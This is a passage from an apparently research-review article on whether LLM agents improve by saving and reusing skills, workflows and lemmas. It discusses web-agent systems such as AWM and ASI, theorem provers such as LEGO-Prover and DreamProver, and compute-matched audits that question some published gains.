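SkillDroid saved calls and also made the agent more reliable at one task. Without skills, the agent deleted a contact in three of eight attempts, and with them it succeeded every time. One successful run was enough to make an unreliable ability reliable, which is a modest form of accumulation. But neither version created a contact in 13 attempts, so SkillDroid never had a successful run to save. It also relied on checks that the researchers wrote for each type of task, which read the phone's state to decide whether a run had worked, and most everyday tasks don't come with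 such checks.

The better reading of SkillDroid's results is that saved skills kept it reliable as the requests got harder. The paper describes SkillDroid as improving with use, but its rise from 87% (13 of 15 requests) to 91% (41 of 45) is too small to show learning. The paper also says the plain agent "degrades" from 80% to 44%, but that agent has no memory, so its score fell because the later requests were harder, not because of use.

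The researchers also interfered with the phone before ten of the requests, and SkillDroid completed seven of them. It dismissed an unexpected dialog box all four times and recovered three of the four times they erased an app's data. It failed both times they revoked a permission, but those requests were for contacts tasks that kept failing even without interference. Each skill covers one task in one app, and Chen and colleagues leave combining skills to future work.

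In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried replay on a wider range of work, including office tasks, science and software engineering. Their system, SkillCache, starts from written skills supplied with each task. One agent follows them once, and another turns the record of that run into a "capsule" of programs and written steps. SkillCache tests the programs by replaying them on the original input. On later requests it runs them in order and calls the model only when a step needs judgement or a program fails.

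On repeat runs of the same 87 tasks, the capsules cut token use by 81% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 74% with the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, while scores stayed about the same. Making all the capsules cost $67 with Sonnet, and reusing each one once saved $64, so they paid for themselves after 1.1 reuses. With Opus, they took 1.5 reuses. Both break even much sooner than in the LATM calculation, partly because an ordinary run makes a median of 14 calls to the expensive model and a capsule removes most of them.

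Making the capsule from a real run was important. Ni and colleagues also had Sonnet write the programs before the task had been attempted. On 58 of 84 tasks, writing and running such a program once took more tokens than following the skill, because the programs often relied on wrong guesses about the files and inputs.

Even a capsule from a real run can fail when the request changes. SkillCache tests the capsule with the original input, so a program with one of the original values written into it will pass. When the researchers tried 66 changed requests, three of Sonnet's capsules gave wrong answers for this reason, although average scores didn't fall.

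SkillCache also makes capsules without knowing whether the first run succeeded. Sonnet's first runs earned only 54% of the available score, so many capsules preserve a procedure that didn't fully work, and part of the saving comes from runs that still fail but use fewer resources. Sometimes a failed run with a capsule doesn't save anything. On a task about Georgia's economy, the first run and the run with the capsule both scored zero, but the first took 53 model calls and the second took 104.

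### How far weak models can rise

Ni and colleagues also gave Opus's capsules to three open-weight models, whose scores rose by 16 to 25 percentage points, nearly to Opus's level. The capsules did not improve Opus's own score, which was 69.2% before and 69.0% after.

One of the three, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also used the capsules that Sonnet had made, and its score rose from 44% to 55%, almost exactly Sonnet's own score. The weaker models apparently perform about as well as whichever model made their tools. On the changed requests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 54% to 92% with Opus's capsules, compared with 97% for Opus, so the weaker models weren't just repeating stored answers.

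A researcher who tracked only the weaker model would therefore see its capability grow quickly and then level off near the tool maker's. To test whether tools raise that limit, researchers have to compare the strongest model using tools it made with the same model writing new code for each task.

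## How quickly do web agents improve by saving routines?

Websites are a harder test of saved routines than LATM's tasks. The same pages recur but the requests differ, and in most of the studies the model that uses a routine also wrote it. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) improved quickly at first but soon levelled off. Later systems that save tested programs did somewhat better. But the benefit has shrunk as models have improved, and in a 2026 comparison using a newer model there was no benefit on average.

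### How a run becomes a workflow

After a successful run, AWM prompts the model to pick out the parts that are likely to recur. If the request was to buy dry cat food and send it to a certain address, the model saves only the routine for finding a product, with `{product-name}` in place of the specific item. Each saved routine, or workflow, has a short description of its goal and a list of steps. Each step records what the page shows, why the agent acts, and the action, such as a click. AWM keeps a separate set of workflows for each website and adds them to the prompt for later tasks on that site.

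In offline mode, AWM writes all its workflows in advance from human-labelled examples, and its memory stays fixed during the test. In online mode, it starts with no workflows and saves new ones as it works through the test tasks one at a time. The judge model selects which runs to learn from without access to the right answers, and the benchmark's own checker is used only for the final score.

### How much the workflows helped

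Wang and colleagues ran AWM's online mode with GPT-4 on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of shopping, forum, software development, content management and map sites. AWM completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best published agent without human-written workflows, a relative gain of 51.1%.

That agent received more information about each page than AWM did. When given the same input as AWM, a text outline of the page's elements, it completed 15.0% of tasks, so the fairer estimate of the gain is 20.5 percentage points. Even this may be a little high, because the baseline's scores on the individual sites suggest a total closer to 18%. AWM also took fewer steps per task, 5.9 against 7.9.

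Many WebArena tasks are near-copies of each other, which helps any agent that saves routines. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, or about three tasks per template. One template might ask for the postcode of a different place in each task. An agent that has saved the steps for one version has most of the solution to the others, so a high score might only show that it can reuse steps on nearly identical tasks.

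Wang and colleagues therefore also ran AWM on 197 tasks that each came from a different template. It completed 33.2% of them, compared with 20.5% for the baseline, so the workflows do help with tasks that are not near-copies of each other. The gain was 12.7 percentage points, compared with 20.5 on the full benchmark. Less repetition probably explains some of the difference, but AWM also had fewer tasks to learn from.

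All of these tasks were still on the same few websites. The Mind2Web benchmark covers many more sites and asks the agent to predict each step of a task. On kinds of website that the benchmark's training examples don't cover, online AWM got 35.5% of steps right, against 18.6% for an earlier system. But a task counts as solved only if every step is right, and online AWM solved few more tasks than the earlier system (1.7% against 1.0%).

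### What the learning curve implies

AWM's learning curve for the map site plots the share of all tasks so far that the agent has solved. This cumulative average rises over about the first 40 tasks and then levels off.

A cumulative average can be misleading about how the agent is doing now. If *C*(*k*) is the share of the first *k* tasks solved, the success rate on the tasks between *a* and *b* is

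(*b* × *C*(*b*) − *a* × *C*(*a*)) / (*b* − *a*).

When the curve is flat, *C*(*a*) and *C*(*b*) are equal, and the formula reduces to that same value. So on a flat stretch, the agent solves new tasks at exactly its average rate so far. While the curve is rising, the agent solves new tasks at a higher rate than the average. A curve that rises and then goes flat therefore implies that the current success rate has fallen, as in this invented example:

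| Tasks | Solved in this stretch | Cumulative average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 25% |
| 21–40 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 40% |
| 41–100 | 24 of 60 (40%) | 40% |

Something like this seems to have happened on the map site. Wang and colleagues write that AWM's lead over the baseline reached 22.5 points after tens of tasks. Over all the map tasks, AWM scored 43.3% and the baseline 25.5%, a lead of 17.8 points. If both leads use the same baseline, the lead narrowed after its peak. Workflows may have helped less with the later tasks, or the peak may have been partly luck.

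This is hard to reconcile with the paper's "snowball effect". If each workflow made the next one easier to learn, the success rate on new tasks should keep rising, and the average would rise with it until the agent approached its maximum. A strong snowball effect would be visible in the average, but a small improvement near the end could be hard to see. In the example above, raising the success rate on the last 20 tasks from 40% to 50% would lift the final average by only two points.

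The postcode workflow shows that AWM can extend an earlier routine, but another of the paper's experiments suggests that such extensions add little to the score. In that experiment, a simple rule saved whole successful runs, removing duplicates and invalid steps, without splitting them into smaller routines or replacing specifics with placeholders. The agent completed 35.6% of WebArena tasks, practically the same as with the full system, though it took slightly more steps (6.3 against 5.9). Most of AWM's benefit probably came from having a relevant worked example in the prompt.

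### Text or code?

Some of the same researchers later tried saving programs instead. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which adds Python functions to the list of actions the agent can take, so one call can replace several clicks.

ASI tests each function before saving it. Suppose the agent has just counted the customer reviews that contain the word "satisfied". It writes one function that opens the reviews page and another that searches it, and rewrites its run to call them. It also deletes any ordinary steps after the last call, because otherwise the run would end by sending the answer the agent had already found, and the test would pass even if the functions did nothing. The agent then restarts the task, runs the shortened version and finishes from there. ASI saves the functions it called if a judge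 model accepts the result and every call changed the page.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent completed 32.7% of WebArena tasks without saved skills, 36.3% with AWM's text workflows and 40.4% with ASI. The paper's abstract reports that ASI improved on the plain agent by 23.5% and on AWM by 11.3%, but these are relative gains. The absolute gains were 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points. ASI also used the fewest steps per task, averaging 5.0, compared with 5.6 for the plain agent and 5.9 for AWM.

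The researchers separated the effect of testing from the effect of using code in an experiment on the shopping site:

| What the agent saved | How it used it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untested text | Read it in the prompt | 32.6% |
| Tested programs | Read them in the prompt | 36.4% |
| Tested programs, rewritten as text | Read them in the prompt | 39.0% |
| Tested programs | Called them as actions | 40.1% |

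Most of the improvement remained when the programs were rewritten as text. Making them callable added only 1.1 points over the text version, or about two of the site's 187 tasks. Testing the routines therefore seems to have mattered more than storing them as code, although the text made from programs was probably also clearer than AWM's. Similarly, AWM's workflows worked about equally well on Mind2Web whether they described actions in code or in words.

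Callable code has a clearer advantage on long, repetitive jobs. In a task to change both the billing and the shipping address on a shopping account, the plain agent ran out of its 50 steps, while AWM needed 27 and ASI needed four. On a small set of such jobs, ASI reached 80% of the checkpoints on average, compared with 59% for AWM and 41% for the plain agent. The researchers wrote these jobs to show what callable skills are good for, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary work is this long and repetitive.

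A saved program's weakness is that it can't check the page between steps. When someone types "New York" into a flight search, for example, the site may list several nearby airports, and a fixed program has no way to pick the right one. ASI's functions also refer to page elements by identifiers that can change when the page updates. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* that a function's later steps may then click on the wrong element, or on nothing.

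*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes a newer agent that combines the two forms. It stores each step as written instructions and adds code once enough successful runs support it. The agent runs the code only if checks on the page pass, and otherwise follows the instructions. It completed 53.7% of tasks on WebArena-Verified, a version of the benchmark, which was 3.9 percentage points more than the best of three rivals that included AWM.

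The combination helped more when the site changed. The researchers froze workflows from one version of the software site GitLab and reused them on two later versions. SKILL.nb did at most 1.7 points worse than when it learned from scratch on the new version, while the competing systems with saved memories lost at least 10 points. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tests whether a routine remains usable after a website changes.

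### Practising before the first task

AWM's online mode and ASI learn from the test tasks themselves. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) instead has its agent practise on each website before it receives any tasks. GPT-4o looks at the site and proposes a short skill to try, such as identifying a pill by its colour and shape on a medical site. The agent attempts it, and if a judge model accepts the attempt, GPT-4o turns it into a Python function. The system then tests the function with model-generated inputs and debugs it if it fails. Each site gets 160 iterations, each an attempt at a new skill or a test of an old one.

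On WebArena, which has slightly more than 800 tasks, the library raised GPT-4o's score from 22.6% to 29.8%, or about 58 additional tasks solved. The agent practised on the five sites for 800 iterations, roughly 14 for each additional task. The number of iterations per additional task falls if the agent keeps using the same sites, since it only has to practise once. On 57 tasks from four live websites, success rose from 40.2% to 56.2%.

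Zheng and colleagues also gave GPT-4o's library to the weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini rose from 9.2% to 14.1%, a gain of 4.9 points, or 53% in relative terms, while GPT-4o gained 7.2 points, or 32%. They write that weaker agents benefit more, which is true only of relative gains. The most dramatic figure, a 133% improvement on the content management site, is a rise from 3.3% to 7.7%. The weaker model did not gain more points than the stronger one on any of the five sites.

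GPT-4o-mini with the library also scored well below GPT-4o without it. In LATM, a tool made by the stronger model almost closed the gap between the weaker model and the stronger one, but the weaker model did not have to choose which function to call. A web agent has to choose among many functions and work out the inputs, and both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o often got this wrong. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, for instance, the agent failed to find the recipe search function already in its library.

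### Do newer models still benefit?

WebArena scores have risen well above AWM's 35.5%, the best published result when its paper came out. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) lists 61.7% for IBM's CUGA agent and 58.1% for OpenAI's computer-using agent. The paper's own system reached 56.3% with a much smaller open model, GLM-4-32B.

WebChallenger keeps a memory of each site, but that memory is a map of pages and menus rather than routines learned from tasks. Removing it lowered the score by 7.6 points on a 165-task subset of WebArena. Changing how the agent reads a page lowered the score by 17.6 points, so the memory was useful but not the main reason for the high score. The researchers ran this test only with GLM-4-32B. GPT-5 scored about ten points higher in the same scaffold, but nobody measured how much the memory contributed to that result.

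The best evidence on AWM and ASI comes from three studies that compared them with an agent that saves nothing. The table shows the percentage of WebArena tasks each agent completed.

| Model and year of study | Nothing saved | AWM | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 15.0 | 35.5 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025) | 32.7 | 36.3 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | 41.4 | 39.3 | 41.0 |

AWM's advantage fell from 20.5 points to 3.6 and then to slightly below zero. The scaffolds differ, so the exact changes between rows mean little, but the overall decline is large. The last row is an average over four sites, reported by Hajimiri and colleagues. All the agents in that row were limited to ten steps per task, and the agent without saved routines used about a quarter fewer tokens than AWM. Scores varied by a point or two between runs, so the row shows no average benefit rather than clear harm.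 The researchers left out the map site because it was unreliable, but this probably makes little difference, since AWM had added only 0.9 points there with Claude.

AWM still helped Gemini by about two points on the forum site when both agents had the same number of steps. When the researchers gave the plain agent 15 steps, which still used fewer tokens than AWM, that lead disappeared too. The 15-step plain agent also had the best average with the two other models they tried, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen 3.6-27B.

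The likely explanation is that newer models already know how to search a shop or fill in a form, so they learn little from a workflow. *FlowEvo* (2026) supports this with results from other kinds of task. Its system of saved, tested programs beats an older system that stores lessons as text, and within the GPT-4.1 family the gap widens as the model gets smaller.

Weak models are also worse at writing routines, which may be why their own libraries don't always help them. Hajimiri and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4-mini wrote poor workflows and then had trouble ignoring them. In FlowEvo's one loss, a small model produced too few programs that passed the tests. Saved routines probably help most when a model can follow them but can't yet manage without them, and has a reliable source of good ones.

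How a system writes up its experience also affects how much that experience helps. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) turned the same past runs into edited skills and into workflows that stayed close to the original runs. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of attempts with the skills, 59.1% with no memory and 55.9% with the workflows. The workflows kept failed attempts and details that mattered only to the old task. The skills helped mostly by keeping the agent to a sound procedure and only rarely by supplying a missing fact.

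These results do not settle the question for the strongest models of late 2026. Hajimiri and colleagues tested three smaller or cheaper models on tasks that rarely require information from earlier ones. An agent that spends months on one company's unusual software might gain much more. *WebArena-Pro* would be a stricter test, because each of its 300 tasks has its own template. In November 2026, two general-purpose coding agents, one running GPT 6.1 Sol and the other Claude Opus 5.5, shared its top score of 62.3%. Kerboua and colleagues did not compare agents with and without saved routines.

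Some researchers now train web skills into the model's weights. Feng, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks*, join short skills into longer chains and train the model on the chains that complete a task. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, trained a small model on about 3,100 short exercises, such as setting a filter or dragging a slider, on artificial websites. This training, combined with a planner that splits tasks into such steps, raised the model's score on a subset of WebArena by 9.3 points, although the model had never practised on those sites. AWM and SkillWeaver instead build a separate store of routines for each website, and *SCAFFOLD* (2026) keeps a library in which new skills build on earlier ones.

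## Are the saved tools reused, or does the gain come from extra computation?

Studies of web agents mostly compare scores. Researchers have gone further with two systems that solve mathematics problems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, by counting how often each reused its saved tools and comparing it with a simpler system given the same amount of computation. Both systems almost never reused a saved tool, and the simpler systems did about as well. A newer system, DreamProver, does reuse its lemmas, and its library probably accounts for much of its success.

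### How LEGO-Prover fills its library

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) presents a system that writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The paper tests the system on miniF2F, a collection of 488 high-school competition problems split evenly into validation and test sets. The system receives each problem with a proof in English and must translate that proof into code that Isabelle accepts.

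Two parts of the system share a library of lemmas. One of them, the prover, breaks the English proof into small steps and lists lemmas that might help. It then retrieves a few similar lemmas from the library, and ChatGPT writes the whole proof with those lemmas in its prompt. Lemmas in the result that pass Isabelle's check go into the library, and the statements of those that fail go onto a list of requests.

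The evolver runs at the same time. It tries to prove the requested lemmas and rewrites saved ones to make them more general, for example by replacing a particular number with a variable.

In one case, the prover had to show that 2 − √2 ≥ 2 − x − 1/(2x) for every positive x. The library already contained the lemma x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2, so the prover copied it into the proof and only had to rearrange the terms.

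After 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover had solved 57.0% of the validation set, compared with 48.0% for the best earlier system, and 50.0% of the test set, compared with 45.5%. Its library had grown to 22,532 lemmas. The 57.0% combines two runs, one using English proofs written by people and one using proofs written by GPT-4. The run with human proofs solved 55.3% on its own.

The developers also ran the system without its library, on the validation set with 50 attempts per problem. The score fell from 50.4% to 47.1%, a difference of about eight problems. The gap widened as the library grew, which they took as a sign that the lemmas were improving the prover. But they had removed the evolver along with the library, and the evolver ran eight processes for every three of the prover's. The version without a library therefore used much less computation per attempt.

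They also read 135 successful proofs and found that 24% drew on a saved lemma. About half of those copied the lemma, and the rest adapted it. This shows that the prover used the library, but not that it reused lemmas across problems. The prover may request a lemma for one problem, and once the evolver proves it, use it only in the solution to that same problem. Of the copied lemmas, 71% had come from requests.

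### One lemma, reused once

In their 2024 audit, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched the logs of successful attempts that LEGO-Prover's developers had released. The prover's prompts on those attempts included 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library, and only one of them appeared word for word in two solutions. The prover might have edited a lemma slightly while copying it, so they also searched for the lemma names alone. Six names appeared in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

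If the lemmas aren't reused across problems, the higher scores need another explanation, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggested self-correction. When Isabelle rejects a lemma, its statement goes onto the request list and the evolver tries again, so each problem gets extra attempts at its hardest steps. These attempts would help even if problems shared no lemmas.

Researchers tested whether sharing a library helps by comparing the normal version, in which problems share one, with a version that gives each problem its own private library. They ran both versions twice on 12 randomly chosen problems, using GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI had retired the original models. Each time, the normal version solved one more problem. The shared lemmas that might have made the difference were basic facts, such as a² ≥ 0.

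This test is too small to settle much. The library's original advantage was 3.3 percentage points, which is less than half a problem out of 12. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that a shared library is also less useful when only 12 problems contribute to it. The reuse count is much better evidence because it covers 495 solutions from the original runs.

### Looking for soft reuse

The audit's searches could not rule out soft reuse, such as adapting a lemma. The LEGO-Prover paper gives an example in which the prover received a lemma about the product 4 × 8 × … × 4n and used it as a model for a new lemma about a product of fractions.

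In their 2025 follow-up, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore applied their word-matching measure of soft reuse. In their published examples, a lemma scores 1 if all its words fit into the proof unchanged, and the score falls as more words would have to be removed.

One problem is to find the value of (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)…(2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴), which is 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸. The prover received a lemma with the general formula for such products and copied it almost exactly, for a score of 0.96. Another lemma in the same prompt, about the function 4ˣ + 6ˣ + 9ˣ, was unrelated to the problem but still scored 0.38 because Isabelle proofs share so much standard wording.

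The scores therefore need to be compared with those of lemmas that the prover had not received. The lemmas in the prompt were more likely than those to have a high score in at least one solution, so the prover did adapt what it received. But they were no more likely to have high scores in two solutions.

Exact copies followed the same pattern. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a lemma from the prompt word for word, but no lemma appeared in more than one of them.

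The evidence against soft reuse is weaker than the evidence against direct reuse. The score depends on shared words in the same order, so it could miss a prover that borrows only the structure of an argument. The example with the two products is partly such a case, since the two lemmas mainly share the layout of a proof by induction.

### What an attempt costs

The follow-up also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, an older method in which the model translates the English proof directly and keeps no library. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. In the last column, LEGO-Prover gets only as many attempts as fit within the baseline's budget.

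| Model | Test problems | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | all 244 | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 49 | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | about 24 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | about 12 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini | about 24 | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| o3-mini | about 12 | 19.4 | 36.1 | 19.4 |

With the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover scored higher than the baseline in every row except the first. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a baseline attempt with the two GPT-4o models and 14 times as much with o3-mini, mostly because of the evolver and the prover's extra step. With GPT-4o-mini, the cost of 100 baseline attempts covered only 17 LEGO-Prover attempts. At equal cost, LEGO-Prover's largest lead was 0.7 points, well within the variation between runs.

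Berlot-Attwell and colleagues added longer baseline runs in case the library's benefit appeared late. With both GPT-4o models, the baseline stayed level with LEGO-Prover or ahead of it. The team couldn't afford these runs with o3-mini, which had cost more than twice what they expected, so this comparison is missing for the model with which LEGO-Prover had its largest lead per attempt.

In the first row, LEGO-Prover solved 25.8% of the test problems with GPT-4o-mini, although its developers had reported 50.0% with older models. The baseline came within three points of its earlier score. Rewording the prompts made no clear difference, so LEGO-Prover may have underperformed for an unknown reason. Because the original models are no longer available, nobody can repeat the original comparison with equal computation.

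### TroVE's fifteen tries

The other audited system, TroVE, has no proof checker. It receives a stream of questions without answers and writes Python programs to solve them (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024, *TROVE*). The model CodeLlama writes 15 programs for each question. Five may use functions from the toolbox, five must create a new function, and five ignore the toolbox.

TroVE runs all 15 programs, discards those that crash, and chooses the most common answer. If several programs give that answer, it picks the one with the fewest operations and saves any new function in it. It also periodically removes functions that have been used fewer than ½ × log₁₀(*n*) times after *n* questions. A function therefore needs two uses to stay between about 100 and 10,000 questions.

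The main test used 3,201 competition questions from the MATH dataset. TroVE beat the plain model in all seven subjects, scoring 25% in algebra, for example, compared with the plain model's 15%. It also did better on questions about tables and images.

TroVE's developers did not publish their logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran the system and got scores within two percentage points of the originals. The final toolboxes contained 15 functions, all in three of the seven subjects. This count excludes saved import statements such as `import math`, which a model would probably write anyway. Only two functions were ever reused in a correct solution. TroVE reused a perfect-square check once and a prime-number check twice, for a total of three successful reuses in 3,201 questions. Both functions are short enough for a model to write afresh each time.

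The researchers then switched off the mode that uses saved functions but kept the total at 15 programs per question. They ran this version five times on four subjects totalling 1,528 questions, a far better test than the one with 12 problems. TroVE did better without its toolbox in three of the four subjects, and the difference was statistically significant in two of them. In number theory, for example, the score rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. TroVE did slightly worse without the toolbox in geometry, where the toolbox had contained only import statements.

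### What the re-evaluation corrected

Berlot-Attwell is also an author of *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, which compared TroVE and the plain model with smaller budgets as well as with 15 tries:

| Tries per question | Plain model | TroVE, with corrected selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | – |
| 3 | 18% | 19% |
| 6 | 21% | 22% |
| 9 | 23% | 24% |
| 12 | 23% | 25% |
| 15 | 24% | 25% |

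The first row suggests that the original gap arose because TroVE had 15 tries and the plain model probably had only one. With a single try, the plain model scores 14%. If every question counts equally, the scores that Wang and colleagues published also come to 14% for the plain model, compared with 22% for TroVE. (The lower figure of 12% for the plain model is an average over the seven subjects, which differ in size.)

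The re-evaluation also found a mistake in the code that had hurt TroVE's performance. The paper describes a single vote among all 15 programs, but the published code held a separate vote within each group of five and then chose among the three winners. This can eliminate the right answer even when it has the most votes overall. Suppose the right answer gets two votes in every group, and a different wrong answer gets three in each. The right answer loses all three group votes, but in a single vote it would win with six votes to three for each wrong answer.

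Correcting this raised TroVE's score from 22% to 25%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the plain model's 24%. The one-point lead was not statistically significant over five runs. Both made the same number of model calls, which if anything favours TroVE, since its runs took 148 hours and the plain model's took 84.

Choosing better among the 15 programs would improve accuracy much more than the toolbox does. At least one program was right for 43% of questions with the plain model and 44% with TroVE, but voting selected a right answer for only 24% and 25%, respectively. Perfect selection would therefore add 19 percentage points to either system.

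### Was there anything to reuse?

A toolbox can't help much if the problems have little in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues raise this objection to their own audit. After looking through MATH, they suspected that its questions are too varied for saved functions to help, and that Python's standard libraries already cover most of what the questions share. LEGO-Prover similarly notes that many miniF2F problems are easy enough to solve without saved lemmas.

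This seems right, and it limits what the audits can show. LEGO-Prover and TroVE gained little from reuse on these problems but might gain more on others. LATM's tools each served 240 questions because the questions were all of one kind. The lemmas ProofEvolve saved were useful later because the researchers had designed the targets to make them useful. In their follow-up, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also doubt that saved tools reduce costs in systems of this type generally. This doubt goes further than their evidence, since LATM did reduce costs on repetitive tasks.

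But if the objection is correct and miniF2F and MATH offer little to reuse, then reuse can't be the reason LEGO-Prover and TroVE scored well on them.

### A library that does get reused

In *DreamProver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) aimed to build a library of lemmas that would transfer to new problems. Their coauthor Xujie Si had also worked on both LEGO-Prover audits.

DreamProver writes proofs in Lean and learns a separate library for each area of mathematics, usually from about 100 practice problems. It works in cycles. In the "wake" stage, it tries to prove the practice problems with the lemmas it has, and it splits the difficult ones into smaller statements. In the "sleep" stage, it groups similar statements and has a language model propose general lemmas that would help prove the statements in each group. A proposed lemma enters the library only if its structure resembles a statement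 in the group, it isn't a near-copy of an existing lemma, and the system can prove it in Lean. When the library is full, the system removes the least-used lemmas.

After five cycles, each library has fewer than 100 lemmas, so all of it fits into the prompt and the system doesn't have to search it. Many of the lemmas are textbook results, such as Nesbitt's inequality, which states that a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2 for positive numbers. A result like that could help with many problems, whereas LEGO-Prover's lemma about 4ˣ + 6ˣ + 9ˣ covered only exponents of the form 12k + 9.

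Zhang and colleagues then froze the libraries and tested them on new problems, with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as the model:

| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Proofs that used a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

Every lemma came from practice problems, so each use in a test proof counts as reuse in the ordinary sense. The audits were stricter and didn't count a lemma's first appearance in a solution. By that standard, there were at most 58 reuses in inequalities, eight in number theory and four in combinatorics. The true numbers could be lower, because one proof may use the same lemma twice. Outside inequalities, most of the lemmas that were used appeared only once. Still, the total is as many as 70 reuses in 167 proofs, compared with one in 495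 for LEGO-Prover.

To test whether the library actually helped, the researchers ran several versions of the system on the 154 inequality problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No library | 55 |
| Large library with retrieval, similar to LEGO-Prover's | 61 |
| One round of learning instead of five cycles | 76 |
| One round, without grouping similar statements | 53 |
| Full system | 104 |

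The full system solved nearly twice as many problems as the version without a library. The version modelled on LEGO-Prover solved only six more problems than the version without a library, which fits the audits. The version that didn't group similar statements did no better than the one without a library. It collected so many lemmas that the useful ones became hard to find. A library's contents seem to matter more than simply having one.

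### Did DreamProver just use more compute?

The comparison with the version that had no library didn't strictly match computation. Zhang and colleagues give no token counts for that version, and the full system had also used computation to learn its lemmas.

Extra computation is unlikely to explain the gap. Both versions appear to have had the same limits on attempts at test time. DreamProver moves on once it has a proof, so the version without a library, which failed more often, probably used more of its attempts. It mainly lacked the computation used for practice. For inequalities, practice took a bit more than a third as many output tokens as the test, according to the published averages. Nobody has tested giving that extra computation to the version without a library. It would probably help a little, but it would have to raise the score from 55 to 104 to close the gap.

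The comparison with the Hilbert system is fairer. Hilbert also splits hard problems into smaller ones, but it keeps no library from one problem to the next. Using the same model, it solved 89 of the inequality problems to DreamProver's 104, and 16 of the number theory problems to DreamProver's 37. The published averages imply that DreamProver used 30% to 45% fewer output tokens per test problem, a smaller saving than the 48% the researchers report.

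Counting the output tokens used in practice, DreamProver and Hilbert used roughly the same number on inequalities and on number theory. In combinatorics, DreamProver solved 26 problems to Hilbert's 17 but used around 40% more tokens in total, because its practice tokens were spread over only 43 test problems. These totals leave out the text the model reads, which is longer when the prompt includes a whole library. Hilbert also differs from DreamProver in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the library's effect.

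DreamProver's results were mixed compared with the plain model's. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 56 of the inequality problems by itself in 32 tries, with about half as many output tokens as DreamProver. On the hardest plane geometry problems, DreamProver solved 14 and GPT-5.3-Codex solved one, and DreamProver used slightly fewer tokens per problem, not counting practice. Lean's standard library doesn't include the axioms and theorems these geometry problems need, so a library of learned lemmas could add more there.

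Together, these results are good evidence of accumulation. With its library, DreamProver can prove theorems that it probably couldn't prove without it, even with somewhat more computation. But the library was finished before the test began, so the test doesn't show that the agent improves as it works.

### Which of the original claims stand?

There is no longer good support for LEGO-Prover's claim that a growing library of reusable lemmas lets a prover tackle increasingly complex problems. The scores may well be accurate, and breaking a proof into lemmas and retrying the ones that fail may be a sensible way to use computation. But there is no good evidence that this works better than trying the whole proof more often.

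TroVE's claim of a large gain on MATH no longer stands, though a gain of about one point remains possible. The results on tables are less clear. The re-evaluation ran the plain model once on each of three datasets, again with 15 tries. The plain model scored 46%, 25% and 15%, compared with TroVE's published scores of 47%, 21% and 18%. So TroVE may keep a small advantage on the third dataset, HiTab, where the tables have complicated nested headings. On image questions, TroVE scored 44% and the plain model 37%, but nobody has rerun that comparison with equal compute.

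The audits didn't test the claim that TroVE makes programs easier for people to check. Wang and colleagues asked six people to judge whether programs written for table questions were correct. The judges took 17.5 seconds per program with TroVE and 25.5 seconds with the plain model, and they were right more often with TroVE (87% against 77%). When the model wrote a new function for every question, the judges were just as accurate but needed 30.7 seconds. With six judges this is weak evidence, but a small set of shared functions may make an AI system's work easier for people to check, even when it doesn't help the system find the answer.

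The audits also weaken claims about systems that nobody has audited. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point to DynaSaur, an agent for general assistant tasks that set a record on its benchmark even though its developers found it rarely reused its saved functions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also knew of no earlier work that had controlled for compute when studying libraries built by language models. The same doubt applies to Voyager's long exploration runs, for which its developers published no reuse count.

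## Do later tools build on earlier ones?

Capability compounds when an agent's saved tools help it make more tools. An agent that reuses its library heavily may still only be accumulating abilities. DreamProver's lemmas helped with many new theorems, but its developers froze the library before the test. Several systems do use saved tools to make more, mainly where later tasks build on earlier ones. On a more ordinary collection of theorems, most of the benefit came from the first thousand saved proofs. One strong model became less reliable when its skills could call other skills.

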